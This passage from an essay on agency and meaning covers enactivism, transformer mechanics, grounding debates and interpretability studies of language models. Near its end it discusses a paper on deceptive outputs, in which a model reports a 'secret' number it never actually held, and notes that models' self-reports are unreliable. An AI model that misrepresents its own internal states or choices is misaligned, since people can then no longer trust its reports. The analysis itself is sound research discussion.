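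Bunge's argument is too quick, because a heart is a thing even if the set of all heart muscle cells is a concept. A better objection is that every push on a molecule in the liquid comes from other molecules, so once we have counted those pushes, the hexagonal pattern seems to cause nothing more. In the Brain Inspired interview, Juarrero is willing to reserve the word "cause" for pushes and to speak of influence by constraint instead.

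That concession makes her view easier to believe but less useful for ruling out machines. If a whole influences its parts only in the sense that their arrangement affects what each part does, then a computer does this too, because the pattern of charges stored in its memory makes some of its switches much more likely to open next. A stronger view, on which the whole adds something that the parts and their arrangement don't determine, might rule computers out. But the liquid example doesn't support that view, because physicists explain the hexagons with ordinary equations for heat and flow.

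Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, also argues for a special kind of causality. He traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and holds that in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. This could mean that we need norms and goals to explain what agents do, which is plausible. It could also mean that physical laws alone can't account for what happens inside agents, which would need a different kind of evidence.

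### Why staying alive should matter

People often act against their own survival. A hunger striker refuses food because of what the refusal means to her government and supporters. She may be succeeding completely at what she is trying to do, even though she would be failing if her body's need to maintain itself were the only standard. A patient who depends on machines because his heart and lungs have stopped working can still understand a joke.

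Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by not restricting norms to biological survival. Habits, patterns of brain activity and social roles can also maintain themselves. Practising a habit, for example, makes it stronger, and neglecting it can make it fade. The hunger striker may be preserving an identity that matters more to her than her body does. This is plausible, but it stretches the idea of self-maintenance a long way. Almost anything people care about can be part of an identity, so it is hard to think of an aim that wouldn't count.

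It is also unclear how self-maintenance could make a state *about* something. The cell's need for energy explains why sugar is good for it, but not whether the signal inside the cell means "sugar", "food" or "more than a moment ago". The frog example has the same difficulty. People can also think about a French politician or a number, which have little to do with keeping them alive. Dretske's bird suggests that standards can come from learning instead, because learning gave one of its internal states something to be wrong about. His account requires the bird to be able to dislike the taste of a monarch butterfly, but never mentions whether the bird produces its own cells.

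Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces enactivism's ideas of value back to Varela's work with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, and finds a problematic ambiguity in how enactivists define value and normativity. Something can be good for a system without the system responding to it *as* good. For example, osmosis may save a cell that does nothing to cause it. To explain how what benefits an organism comes to matter from its point of view, the theory relies on the organism regulating its own behaviour according to its needs.

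This is also how the theory can exclude hurricanes. The philosopher Mark Bickhard compared a bacterium with a candle flame, which keeps itself going because its heat melts wax and draws in fresh air. A bacterium that has been swimming the wrong way can tumble to change direction, but a flame has no other way to behave if the wax runs low, and a hurricane seems more like the flame in this respect.

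### Building something that has to keep going

This does not limit agency to things made by nature. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a living organism is an agent if it regulates its interactions with its surroundings, but that an agent need not be alive in the ordinary sense. Their definition concerns how a system's processes depend on one another now, so Swampman would qualify as soon as he started breathing, and so would a cell that chemists had assembled from separate ingredients.

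Most existing robots fail the test, which other writers later applied to chatbots. A robot that seeks out a charger when its battery is low looks like a hungry animal, but if it doesn't reach the charger, somebody can recharge and restart it a month later, because its motors and circuits continue to exist without its activity. A bacterium that stops for a month without food may break down beyond recovery. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore want a robot to benefit or suffer from its actions because they affect whether its own organisation continues. They also say that a system that merely optimises a function somebody else has fixed isn't a model of agency.

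A designer might meet these demands without imitating a cell. One suggestion is to look for self-maintenance in behaviour, for example in a robot whose habits survive only as long as it keeps acting on them. The robot would then have something to lose even with a full battery. But its designer would have set how quickly its habits fade, much as evolution set how quickly a cell starves. If having a designer disqualifies the robot, the theory needs a reason that doesn't also disqualify the cell that the chemists assembled.

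Simulations are harder to judge. In 1974 Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe described a computer model in which simulated particles link up into a boundary around a catalyst. The catalyst makes more particles, which repair the boundary when its links decay. Each process depends on the others, much as in a cell. Searle would say that the simulated cell is no more alive than a simulated rainstorm is wet, because physically, a computer is only updating its memory, and the computer stays intact when the boundary breaks down. Someone who thinks that only the pattern of dependence matters could reply that the computer is just part of the simulated cell's environment, as the water is part of the bacterium's.

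## Whether language models have context and meaning (2017 to 2026)

A language model has no membrane to repair and can't starve, so in Varela's view none of its inputs matter to it. Dretske and Millikan, however, argue that meaning comes from a history of learning or selection, and language models have a long history of training. Whether training is the right kind of history depends partly on how the models work.

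### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published in 2017. A transformer divides a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a *vector*, a list of numbers. A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, apart from some numbers that mark its position. "Bank" therefore starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about mortgages.

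The next step, *attention*, mixes information from different tokens. To simplify, suppose that each vector has only two numbers, the first for money and the second for water, and that "bank" starts at (1, 1). In "the river bank", the program compares "bank" with each word by multiplying their vectors number by number and adding up the results to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results.

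| Word | Vector (money, water) | Score with "bank" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.06 |
| river | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.47 |
| bank | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.47 |

The new vector for "bank" is the weighted sum of all three:

0.06 × (0, 0) + 0.47 × (0, 2) + 0.47 × (1, 1) = (0.47, 1.41)

"Bank" has moved towards water. In "the savings bank", with "savings" at (2, 0), the same calculation gives (1.41, 0.47), so "bank" moves towards money instead.

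A real model has thousands of numbers in each vector, and nobody decides what they stand for. It also uses learned weights to turn each vector into three others, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The scores compare one token's query with other tokens' keys, and the sum adds up their values. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the full formula:

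Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, *d* is the length of a key, and *softmax* turns scores into weights. GPT-3 (2020) performs this operation 96 times in parallel in each of its 96 layers, with further calculations between layers.

In models that generate text, the vector for a token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" can't change when "river" arrives, but the vector for "river" can combine information from both words. Lashley's listeners had a similar problem when "canoe" came at the end of his sentence about "rapid righting". A transformer doesn't have to correct the earlier vector, because everything it computes afterwards can draw on both words.

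The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "She fell asleep on the river", it might give "bank" 0.7 and "bed" 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 shared among thousands of other tokens. In *autoregressive generation*, the program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the model supplies only the probabilities. The rule for drawing from them is separate, and changing it can make the same model's writing more predictable or more varied.

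Training sets a model's weights. For each token in a huge collection of text, the training program computes a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave the token that came next. The penalty is 1 if *p* was a half and 3 if *p* was an eighth. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. In later rounds, it adjusts the same weights using examples of good answers and people's preferences between answers. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

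### A state that the tokens can replace

Running the model on the whole text for every new token would repeat a lot of computation. To write 1,000 tokens from a one-token prompt, it would have to process 1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens. But a token's vectors never depend on later tokens, so the program can store each token's keys and values in a key-value cache and process only the newest token each time, for a total of 1,000.

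The cache looks like an internal state because the model's response to the newest token depends on what the cache contains. But if the cache is deleted, the program can recompute it from the tokens, apart from tiny rounding differences. The token history can therefore replace the cache in a description of the model, just as the history of presses replaced the lamp's state. All three readings of "only responds to prior inputs" fit the same model, depending on what we count as an input.

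| What counts as an input | What fixes the probabilities for the next token | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| the whole text so far | that text | memoryless |
| the newest token | that token and the cache | stateful |
| each token in turn | all the tokens so far | history-determined |

van Duijn and colleagues choose the first description and call language models "memory-less functions". A chatbot seems to remember what someone told it earlier because the program around the model sends the earlier conversation again with each new message. But this doesn't make the model like a doorbell, because a prompt can carry a hundred pages of context and a press carries none. If a patient asks "And the other one?", her earlier question about her left kidney is part of the same input.

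The memoryless reading is therefore true of a language model, but it no longer supports the argument's conclusion. A defender of the argument has to say that the text, however long, leaves out something relevant. The *context window*, the amount of text the model can take into account, sets one limit. Lin distinguishes this contextual memory from what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, and from files that the surrounding program keeps. A remark that drops out of the window can't affect the answer unless it has been saved.

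Each reply in Block's list of conversations also depended on everything said so far, so responding to a long text doesn't show that a system understands it. But the list needed a separate entry for every conversation, while a transformer processes them all with one set of weights. In this respect, a transformer is more like Pascal's adding machine.

### Neighbouring words and the wider situation

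Philosophers of language disagree about how much of a sentence's meaning comes from context. If somebody paints a plant's brown leaves green, "The leaves are green" may be true when a decorator says it and false when a botanist does. Semantic minimalists hold that a sentence has a literal meaning that stays the same across contexts, and that speakers add to it. Radical contextualists hold that a word's standing meaning is too incomplete to contribute to a true or false claim without context.

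Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, finds that the theory of meaning that would match how a transformer processes words lies between these two. The starting vectors behave like standing meanings. In BERT, an early transformer, the vectors nearest to "horse" include those for "dog", "cattle" and "cow". But attention changes a word's vector in practically every use, even when nothing about the word requires a change. Whole sentences also seem to have no fixed meaning, because the vectors for "Birds fly" differ when the sentence follows "London is the capital of England."

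BERT initially uses a single vector for a word's unrelated meanings. The vector for "rock" covers both geology and music, so its neighbours include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk". The surrounding words then shift the vector towards one meaning. A dictionary would give "rock" two entries, as it does for "bank".

Grindrod assumes that transformers interpret the sentences they receive, but adds that readers who doubt this can treat transformers as scientific models of a system that does. Even as models, they are relevant to the philosophical debate over radical contextualism. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore argued that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. A program that changes the vector for every word to suit its context and still produces relevant replies is some evidence that pervasive dependence on context needn't make communication impossible.

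Durt (2025), in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text*, rejects the assumption that language models interpret anything. He uses *co-text* for the surrounding text alone, whereas context includes the situation in which people use the text. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on who is speaking to whom and what they think of the paper. In Durt's view, a language model relates tokens only to other tokens. A reader who learns that a *shehnai* is a sort of Indian oboe understands the word a little better because she already knows something about India and oboes. If she knew only how often these words occur together, she would learn nothing about the instrument.

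The two accounts are partly compatible. Grindrod's explanation of how a word's vector comes to depend on its neighbours is about co-text, and it holds whether or not the model understands any of the words. But Durt also makes the stronger claim that adding cameras and motors wouldn't help, because their signals would reach the model as more data related to other data. This argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to people, whose eyes send signals that reach the brain as activity related to other activity.

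Durt has a better reason for doubt, which is that children's surroundings already mean something to them before they learn to speak. A child who hears the word "cat" may have chased a cat and watched other people stroke it. If Durt is right, the model lacks a life in which things matter, rather than another type of input. This view is close to those of Dreyfus and Varela.

Durt suggests asking how far co-text can make up for missing context. He thinks it can do so to a remarkable extent because people's writing is bound up with the situations in which they write. For example, if a colleague called a paper unreadable in an email on Monday, his emailed praise for it on Tuesday is probably sarcastic, and a model that has both emails can use the first to interpret the second. If he had only rolled his eyes in the corridor instead, neither the model nor a friend who had only the emails would have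 evidence of the sarcasm.

### Familiar words on an invented grid

The surrounding text can do more than select one of a word's existing meanings. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a text could give familiar words a new arrangement. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, then made a list by repeatedly moving at random from one word to a neighbouring one. They gave this list, which didn't mention the grid, to Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta.

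At each stage, the experimenters averaged the model's internal vectors for each word over the latest 50 tokens and plotted them in two dimensions. As the list grew longer, the plotted words came to form a recognisable grid. In another test, the words lay on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. Their vectors were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides in a late one.

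To measure the change, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

*A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise, and *h*ᵢ is the vector for word *i*. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. Suppose apple, car and bird form a line in that order, and a single number represents each word. If the numbers are 0, 5 and 1, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41, counting each pair once. If they are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 2. The words' vectors remained distinct, so the energy was not low because they had all collapsed into one. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions of the next word began to improve rapidly.

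The words' ordinary meanings sometimes persisted. When the experimenters arranged the days of the week in a new order around a ring, the usual order from Monday to Sunday still dominated the geometry of the model's representations. The new order appeared only in less prominent dimensions, but with enough text the model did predict the next day according to the new order.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation than that the model infers the grid and then uses it to make predictions. Transformers contain *induction circuits*, groups of attention operations that follow a simple rule: if B came after A earlier in the text, predict B the next time A appears. Consecutive words in the list are always neighbours on the grid, so this rule gives correct predictions without using the grid. Disabling these operations made the model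 much worse at the task. The grid in the vectors might also be a by-product of mixing each word's vector with the previous word's, which would make neighbours' vectors more alike.

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a model predicted steps between neighbouring points that the experimenters had left out of the text. This is harder to explain by copying, because the induction rule has nothing to copy if B has never followed A. A map of the grid would explain the success, but so might a looser rule about words that share several neighbours.

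Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use such a layout for anything else. They found the same changes in geometry in four open models. They then gave the models a few examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it, and asked for a new pair. The models did badly, and some of their better results on a four-by-four grid were only about 40 per cent. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models scored over 75 per cent on the same grid, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty.

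Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in a given context if it plays no causal role in the response. The models' layouts seem to have been largely inert in the new task. Tolman's late-fed rats, by contrast, used what they had learnt as soon as there was food. The distinction matters for Dretske's account, in which a state that carries information but doesn't control behaviour, such as a tree ring, is not a belief.

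The same study tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, models from 2025 that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Removing the written reasoning made the larger of these two worse but sometimes improved the smaller one, so the reasoning doesn't fully explain how they use a layout. More recent models may do better, but the result shows why finding a structure in a model's vectors isn't enough to conclude that the model uses it.

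### The octopus on the cable

None of these experiments shows what the words refer to. The model's grid would look the same if "apple" and "sand" were the names of railway stations. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model can never learn what words refer to from text alone.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it uses statistics to learn which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. Its small talk is convincing. When the islander describes a catapult she has made for throwing coconuts, it can send the sort of praise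 that has followed similar messages before. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and understanding as recovering that intention from the expression. The octopus in their thought experiment has only the expressions, so it has no way to learn what the speakers intend.

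The story combines a prediction with a claim about meaning. The prediction has held up badly, since today's language models can give sensible advice about bears, drawing on the great deal people have written about them. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Their claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction. Even if the octopus sent perfect instructions, they would say that only the islander connected the words with sticks. This is much the same objection as Searle's. Researchers remain divided about it. Van Duijn and colleagues mention a 2022 survey in which about half of the language researchers who answered thought that a model trained only on text could gain more than a trivial understanding of language.

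In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid world described in text. The model then used other direction words correctly, even after the experimenters had rotated the whole world. It failed when they scrambled which words went with which directions. This suggests that training on text had given the words relations to one another that matched the relations between directions. If so, connecting a few of these words to the world might be enough to connect the rest. But the grid world was also text, so the experiment connected words to more symbols, and someone still has to connect those symbols to actual places.

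Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argued in 2024 that this connection has to come from action. A living creature both predicts and controls its sensations, so it keeps testing its picture of the world by intervening. A system that passively absorbs other people's sentences can't do this. Someone who only watches a barometer fall before every storm might think that the falling needle causes the storm, but pushing the needle down would soon correct the mistake. Dewey's child learnt about candles in a similar way, by reaching for one.

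Still, many texts report what happened when somebody intervened, including by pushing a barometer's needle. A reader who has never touched a barometer can learn from them that the needle doesn't cause storms. So passive training on text doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning the results of experiments. Pezzulo and colleagues' argument is stronger as a claim about what makes the words in those reports meaningful to a reader, since a person who reads about pushing a needle has pushed other things, and a text-trained model has not.

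### Whether training is the right kind of history

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue instead that training itself can connect a model's states with the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that they distinguish five kinds of grounding. They consider the most important to be *referential* grounding, which links a state to what it is about through causal and historical relations. They think some models trained only on text have it, but they don't claim that these models therefore understand language.

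One argument draws on theories like Dretske's and Millikan's and sets two conditions for a state to have meaning. The state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history that gave it the function of carrying that information. Text can help meet the first condition because facts affect what people write. Most people who write that Canberra is the capital of Australia do so partly because it is. Patterns in text therefore carry information about Australia, much as tree rings carry information about rainfall.

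Training also resembles the learning of Dretske's bird. Suppose a state C tends to occur in a model when a text concerns Australia's capital. At first, C has little effect on what the model produces. The training program strengthens the connections that lead from C to "Canberra", because this reduces the penalty. In Dretske's terms, the training is a structuring cause of the model's answer, and the user's question is the triggering cause. Nobody had to notice C and connect it to the output, whereas an engineer has to connect the metal strip in a thermostat.

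But this stage of training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, including their mistakes. Suppose that in every hundred texts containing "The capital of Australia is", 90 continue with "Canberra" and 10 with "Sydney". The average penalty is lowest if the model gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 1 would be right about Australia, but its penalty for the ten "Sydney" texts would be infinite.

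That makes it unclear whether C is about a city or about the word that usually comes next, the same question the frog's signal raised. On Millikan's account, the answer depends on what the later parts of the model need from C to do their job. If their job is to predict the next token, they need C to correlate with a certain pattern of words, and whether the words are true matters only indirectly.

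Later rounds of training can change the standard. Someone who compares two answers may prefer "Canberra" because it is the capital, so a fact about Australia helps explain why C gained more control over the output. This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière give special weight to training on human preferences, although they think a model can achieve referential grounding in limited domains without it. The people comparing answers can also be wrong. If 85 of every 100 answers they prefer are true and 15 only sound true, the model's states may have the function of tracking what people find convincing, which is the same problem as with the monarchs and viceroys. Rewarding a model for writing programs that pass a test relies less on opinion, because a program that doesn't run will fail however convincing it looks.

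A critic could object that the engineers set all these standards. A dog's trainer also decides that finding truffles counts as success, yet the dog really does learn to recognise their smell. The critic can reply that the training depends on the dog's own liking for treats, and that a language model has nothing like this. But Dretske's and Millikan's definitions, which concern what a state indicated and why it came to have its effects, don't clearly require it. A critic who thinks its absence is decisive is therefore adding a further condition, probably one like Varela's.

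Meanings that a model picks up from a prompt raise a separate question. If a user says that "Strawberry" is the name of a new telephone, the model can use the word that way without any change to its weights. Selection hasn't had time to favour a state for that telephone. But Millikan allows a state to get its function from the inherited way of learning that produced it, and training may similarly have favoured whatever lets a model use new names correctly. Lepori and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since a state that a prompt produces may have little effect on later tasks.

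Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that any such internal history could be enough. On this view, asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and that the speaker may have to answer for. When a model's answer to a patient gives twice the safe dose, people decide that the answer is wrong and bear responsibility for acting on it. Fenoglio holds that this would remain true however capable the model became, because no amount of behaviour can establish that somebody has a place in the practice of holding one another to account.

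This is a reasonable account of what it takes to promise or testify, but it is less plausible as an account of everything that can be true or false. On Dretske's account, the bird that avoids a harmless butterfly is mistaken even though it has never had to justify itself to anyone. A language model could likewise have states that represent things correctly or incorrectly without being able to promise or testify.

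### Othello boards, taxi routes and orbits

Experiments can partly answer the question of what a model's states track. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on written sequences of moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board and turn over each other's discs. The model's only task was to predict legal next moves, and the researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board.

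The experimenters then trained a *probe*, a separate program that predicts each square's contents from the model's internal vectors. The probe succeeded, but it might have worked out the board itself rather than found it in the vectors. So the experimenters edited the vectors to match a board with a different disc on it, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler, linear probe could read the board if it labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white", because the model represented the board from the point of view of whichever player was about to move.

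The experiment is better evidence than a successful probe alone because it measured both what information the model contained and whether that information affected its output. It also fits Dretske's account well, because the position of the discs determines which moves are legal, which helps explain why training gave these states control over the output. However, the states could equally well be about another game with the same structure. An accurate record of a board is also a small part of what people mean when they ask whether a language model understands English.

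Later tests found that such models aren't always coherent. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, which could predict the next turn almost perfectly. Their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced unusual but valid detours. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the predictions, it contained impossible streets and flyovers. In the same study, an Othello model trained on random games passed tests of coherence, but one trained on championship games did not. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that random play covers far more of the possible positions than good play does, and that sensible taxi drivers likewise take only some of the possible routes.

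Vafa and colleagues asked a harder question in *What has a foundation model found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the paths of planets, which it learnt to predict accurately. Newton explained such paths by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Under Newton's law of gravity, the force falls to a quarter if the distance doubles. The experimenters adapted the model to predict forces to test whether it had learned this law. The force laws they recovered from it weren't Newton's and didn't carry over well to new problems.

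So a system can predict its inputs very well without finding the simplest explanation of them. The transformer may still have had a model of the planets. Richens and colleagues count an approximation of how one state leads to the next as a world model, and by that standard this transformer did well. Kepler also described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and his words were still about planets. But the result is a reason not to infer from good predictions that a system grasps why things happen, which is part of what people usually mean by understanding.

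Tests on language show a similar unevenness. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was a likely one, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely, even though the decoding rule was the same. Later models that reason step by step do much better, although the likelihood of the answer still affects them. In another study, models correctly defined a rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it. A person who could define the scheme would be unlikely to fail this way, so a good definition is less reliable evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

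Researchers have also tested whether a model's statements about its own states depend on those states. Fenoglio discusses an experiment by Jack Lindsey, who inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and examined the model's reports about itself. The insertion sometimes affected the reports, which suggests that the reports weren't just imitations of how people talk about their minds. But the model's ability to report its own states was limited and highly unreliable. A report can depend on an internal state without that state being about anything outside the system, as with a printer's low-ink warning.

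### Models with pictures and actions

Many language models now receive images and sound as well as text, and some control other programs. The octopus had none of these connections, so the story fits current systems less well than it fitted the models of 2020. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a system that deletes a file and then can't open it. For this system, the words "delete" and "file" are now connected to an action it took and to the result.

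Adding images to the training data has helped less than one might expect. A 2023 study found that models trained on images and text struggled with basic spatial relations such as "left of" and "under", and van Duijn and colleagues cite a large 2026 study in which many such problems persist. These models receive visual input, so its absence alone can't explain their mistakes. The mistakes also don't show that vision contributes nothing to meaning, since a person who confuses left and right may still know what a cup is.

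Action could matter more, if Pezzulo and colleagues are right. But when a model deletes a file, the result usually reaches it as text in its context window, and changes its weights only if engineers use the episode in later training. If they do, the model's history includes the consequences of its own outputs as well as other people's sentences, which makes it more like the bird's. As far as van Duijn and colleagues know, nobody has yet tested whether this changes the representations that researchers have found in text-trained models.

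## Whether language-model systems act (2023 to 2026)

A *language-model agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, and usually with stored notes, so that its outputs change what it later receives. When such a program deletes a file, the file is gone whether or not the word "file" means anything to the model. It is less clear whether the program has acted or only the person who gave the instruction has. Software companies routinely call these programs agents. Philosophers disagree about whether they are agents, partly because they disagree about what agency requires.

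### A chatbot and a bacterium

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue against calling ChatGPT an agent. They apply three conditions for minimal agency, all of which a swimming bacterium meets: it is an individual, it has its own norms, and it is a source of its interactions with its surroundings. In their view, ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

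They find it hard even to say what the individual would be. The model's weights are a set of operations that stay the same whatever text passes through them. The text changes, but it doesn't maintain anything. The chips would continue to exist whether they ran the model, a spreadsheet or nothing.

As for norms, engineers choose the penalty that training reduces, and a wrong answer does not damage the chatbot that gives it. Barandiaran and Almendros see a symptom of this in the way a model can often find an error in its own answer when asked, but otherwise carries on. Developers now train models to check their work as they go, as the two philosophers mention, which weakens this evidence. Their underlying point still holds, since a model could learn to correct itself without having anything to lose from being wrong. They call a model's output "purpose-structured" because the model learnt from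 writing by people who had purposes. A chatbot's letter of complaint, for example, is organised around getting a refund, although the chatbot has no use for the money.

The third charge is that a chatbot is "fundamentally reactive", meaning that it has no internal state and produces nothing until a prompt arrives. This is the old argument about input-driven systems, and Barandiaran and Almendros qualify it almost immediately. They grant that a model's outputs return to it as inputs, and that a model with the right tools and memory can partly escape its reactive nature. How far it escapes depends on the system.

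### Three systems that might be reactive

A single forward pass, in which a model computes the probabilities for one token, is memoryless, so the charge is fair here.

A model writing an answer is a different case, because each token it produces joins the input for the next. If a 20-token question gets a 2,000-token answer, by the end 99 per cent of the text the model is responding to is its own. The question still starts the process and, together with the weights and the random draws, determines the whole answer. But that makes the system reactive only in the history-determined sense, and people may be reactive in that sense too.

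An agent with tools can also change things outside its transcript. It might write a file and read it an hour later, much as the robot Herbert used the can in its hand to determine which way to turn. It might install a program to open a type of document it couldn't open before. This comes close to the requirement Barandiaran and colleagues applied to the bacterium in 2009, that an agent should sometimes change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other.

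| System | What fixes the next output | Is "reactive" a fair description? |
|---|---|---|
| one forward pass | the present text | yes |
| a model writing an answer | the prompt, the tokens so far and the random draws | only in the history-determined sense |
| an agent with tools and notes | the instruction, its notes, the results of earlier steps and the random draws | only in the history-determined sense, and it also brings about many of its own inputs |

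Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to keep track of what he is doing and why. They say he uses these to regain the agency he lost to amnesia. The comparison helps the other side more than it helps them, because if notes can restore Leonard's agency, then someone can keep their memory on paper and still have agency. They could reply that Leonard had something the notes didn't supply, such as a body to feed and a wish for revenge. I think that is the right reply, but it makes their argument depend on the model's lack of norms rather than its lack of memory.

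### What writing things down adds

Writing intermediate steps also changes what a transformer can compute. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

Five cups stand in a row, each hiding a ball of a different colour. Someone swaps two cups, then another two, and so on, and the task is to say where every ball ends up. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, its longest chain of operations that each depend on the previous one is the same length for ten swaps as for ten thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that this limits a single pass to a class of problems called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Most computer scientists believe that tracking the balls through an arbitrarily long series of swaps is outside this class, though nobody has proved it.

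The task becomes easy if the model can write down the new order after each swap:

- start: red, blue, green, white, black
- swap the first and third: green, blue, red, white, black
- swap the third and fifth: green, blue, black, white, red

Each line depends only on the line above and the next swap. The bedside lamp problem doesn't need to be worked out line by line, because a fixed-depth circuit can count the presses without following them in order.

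If *n* is the length of the input, the results are roughly as follows.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log *n* | at most slightly more |
| proportional to *n* | among other things, any yes-or-no sorting of strings that a machine with finitely many states can do |
| up to any fixed power of *n* | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

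The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the transformer become slightly more precise as the input gets longer, and that attention takes an idealised form in which the highest-scoring tokens share all the weight equally. For the rows with more steps, it also assumes a small change to how standard transformers rescale their vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Real models also have a limited context window, so they can't keep writing steps forever.

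Even so, this is a good reason not to judge a language-model system by what one pass can do. A single pass through a transformer is too shallow to follow a long process, but the model can follow one by using its transcript. Computing power is poor evidence of agency, though, since a laptop running payroll software can also solve polynomial-time problems, while the bacterium can't follow the cups.

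### A rhyme and a secret number

Calling a system reactive may also suggest that it never prepares for what comes later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for preparation inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The model might have chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line, or it might have chosen the word before it started the line.

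The researchers had already identified patterns of internal activity that go with particular words. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in the pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme. They tried such substitutions on 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the substituted word about 70 per cent of the time.

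This resembles the case of Lashley's speaker who said "queer old dean", because something about a later word was already active and affected the earlier ones. The pattern for "rabbit" also guided the whole line, shaping it so that the word would make sense when it came. A wayward causal chain lacks this kind of guidance, as when the climber's intention made his hand slip. Since the pattern is a product of the tokens so far, a state completely determined by past inputs can still be directed at something that hasn't happened yet. The experiment doesn't show that the model wanted a rhyme, and the plan it concerns was about eight words long.

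*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a case in which the preparation is missing. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and to reply only "DONE". After more conversation, the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". The model had not been keeping 7 in mind, though its answer naturally suggests that it had.

Suppose, however, that the program makes no random draws until the final answer. Every run then has the same tokens up to that point, so the model is in the same state. If it says "7" in one run and "3" in another, the difference must have arisen in the last draw. Two people who had secretly picked 7 and 3 would have differed before they answered. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. The limitation comes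 from this arrangement of the game, since an agent that wrote "7" in a private file before replying would have had a secret number.

So a conversation can read as if a model had made a decision when it hadn't, and the rhyme shows that a model can also have prepared something that nobody could see. The output alone doesn't establish whether a model has decided or prepared anything.

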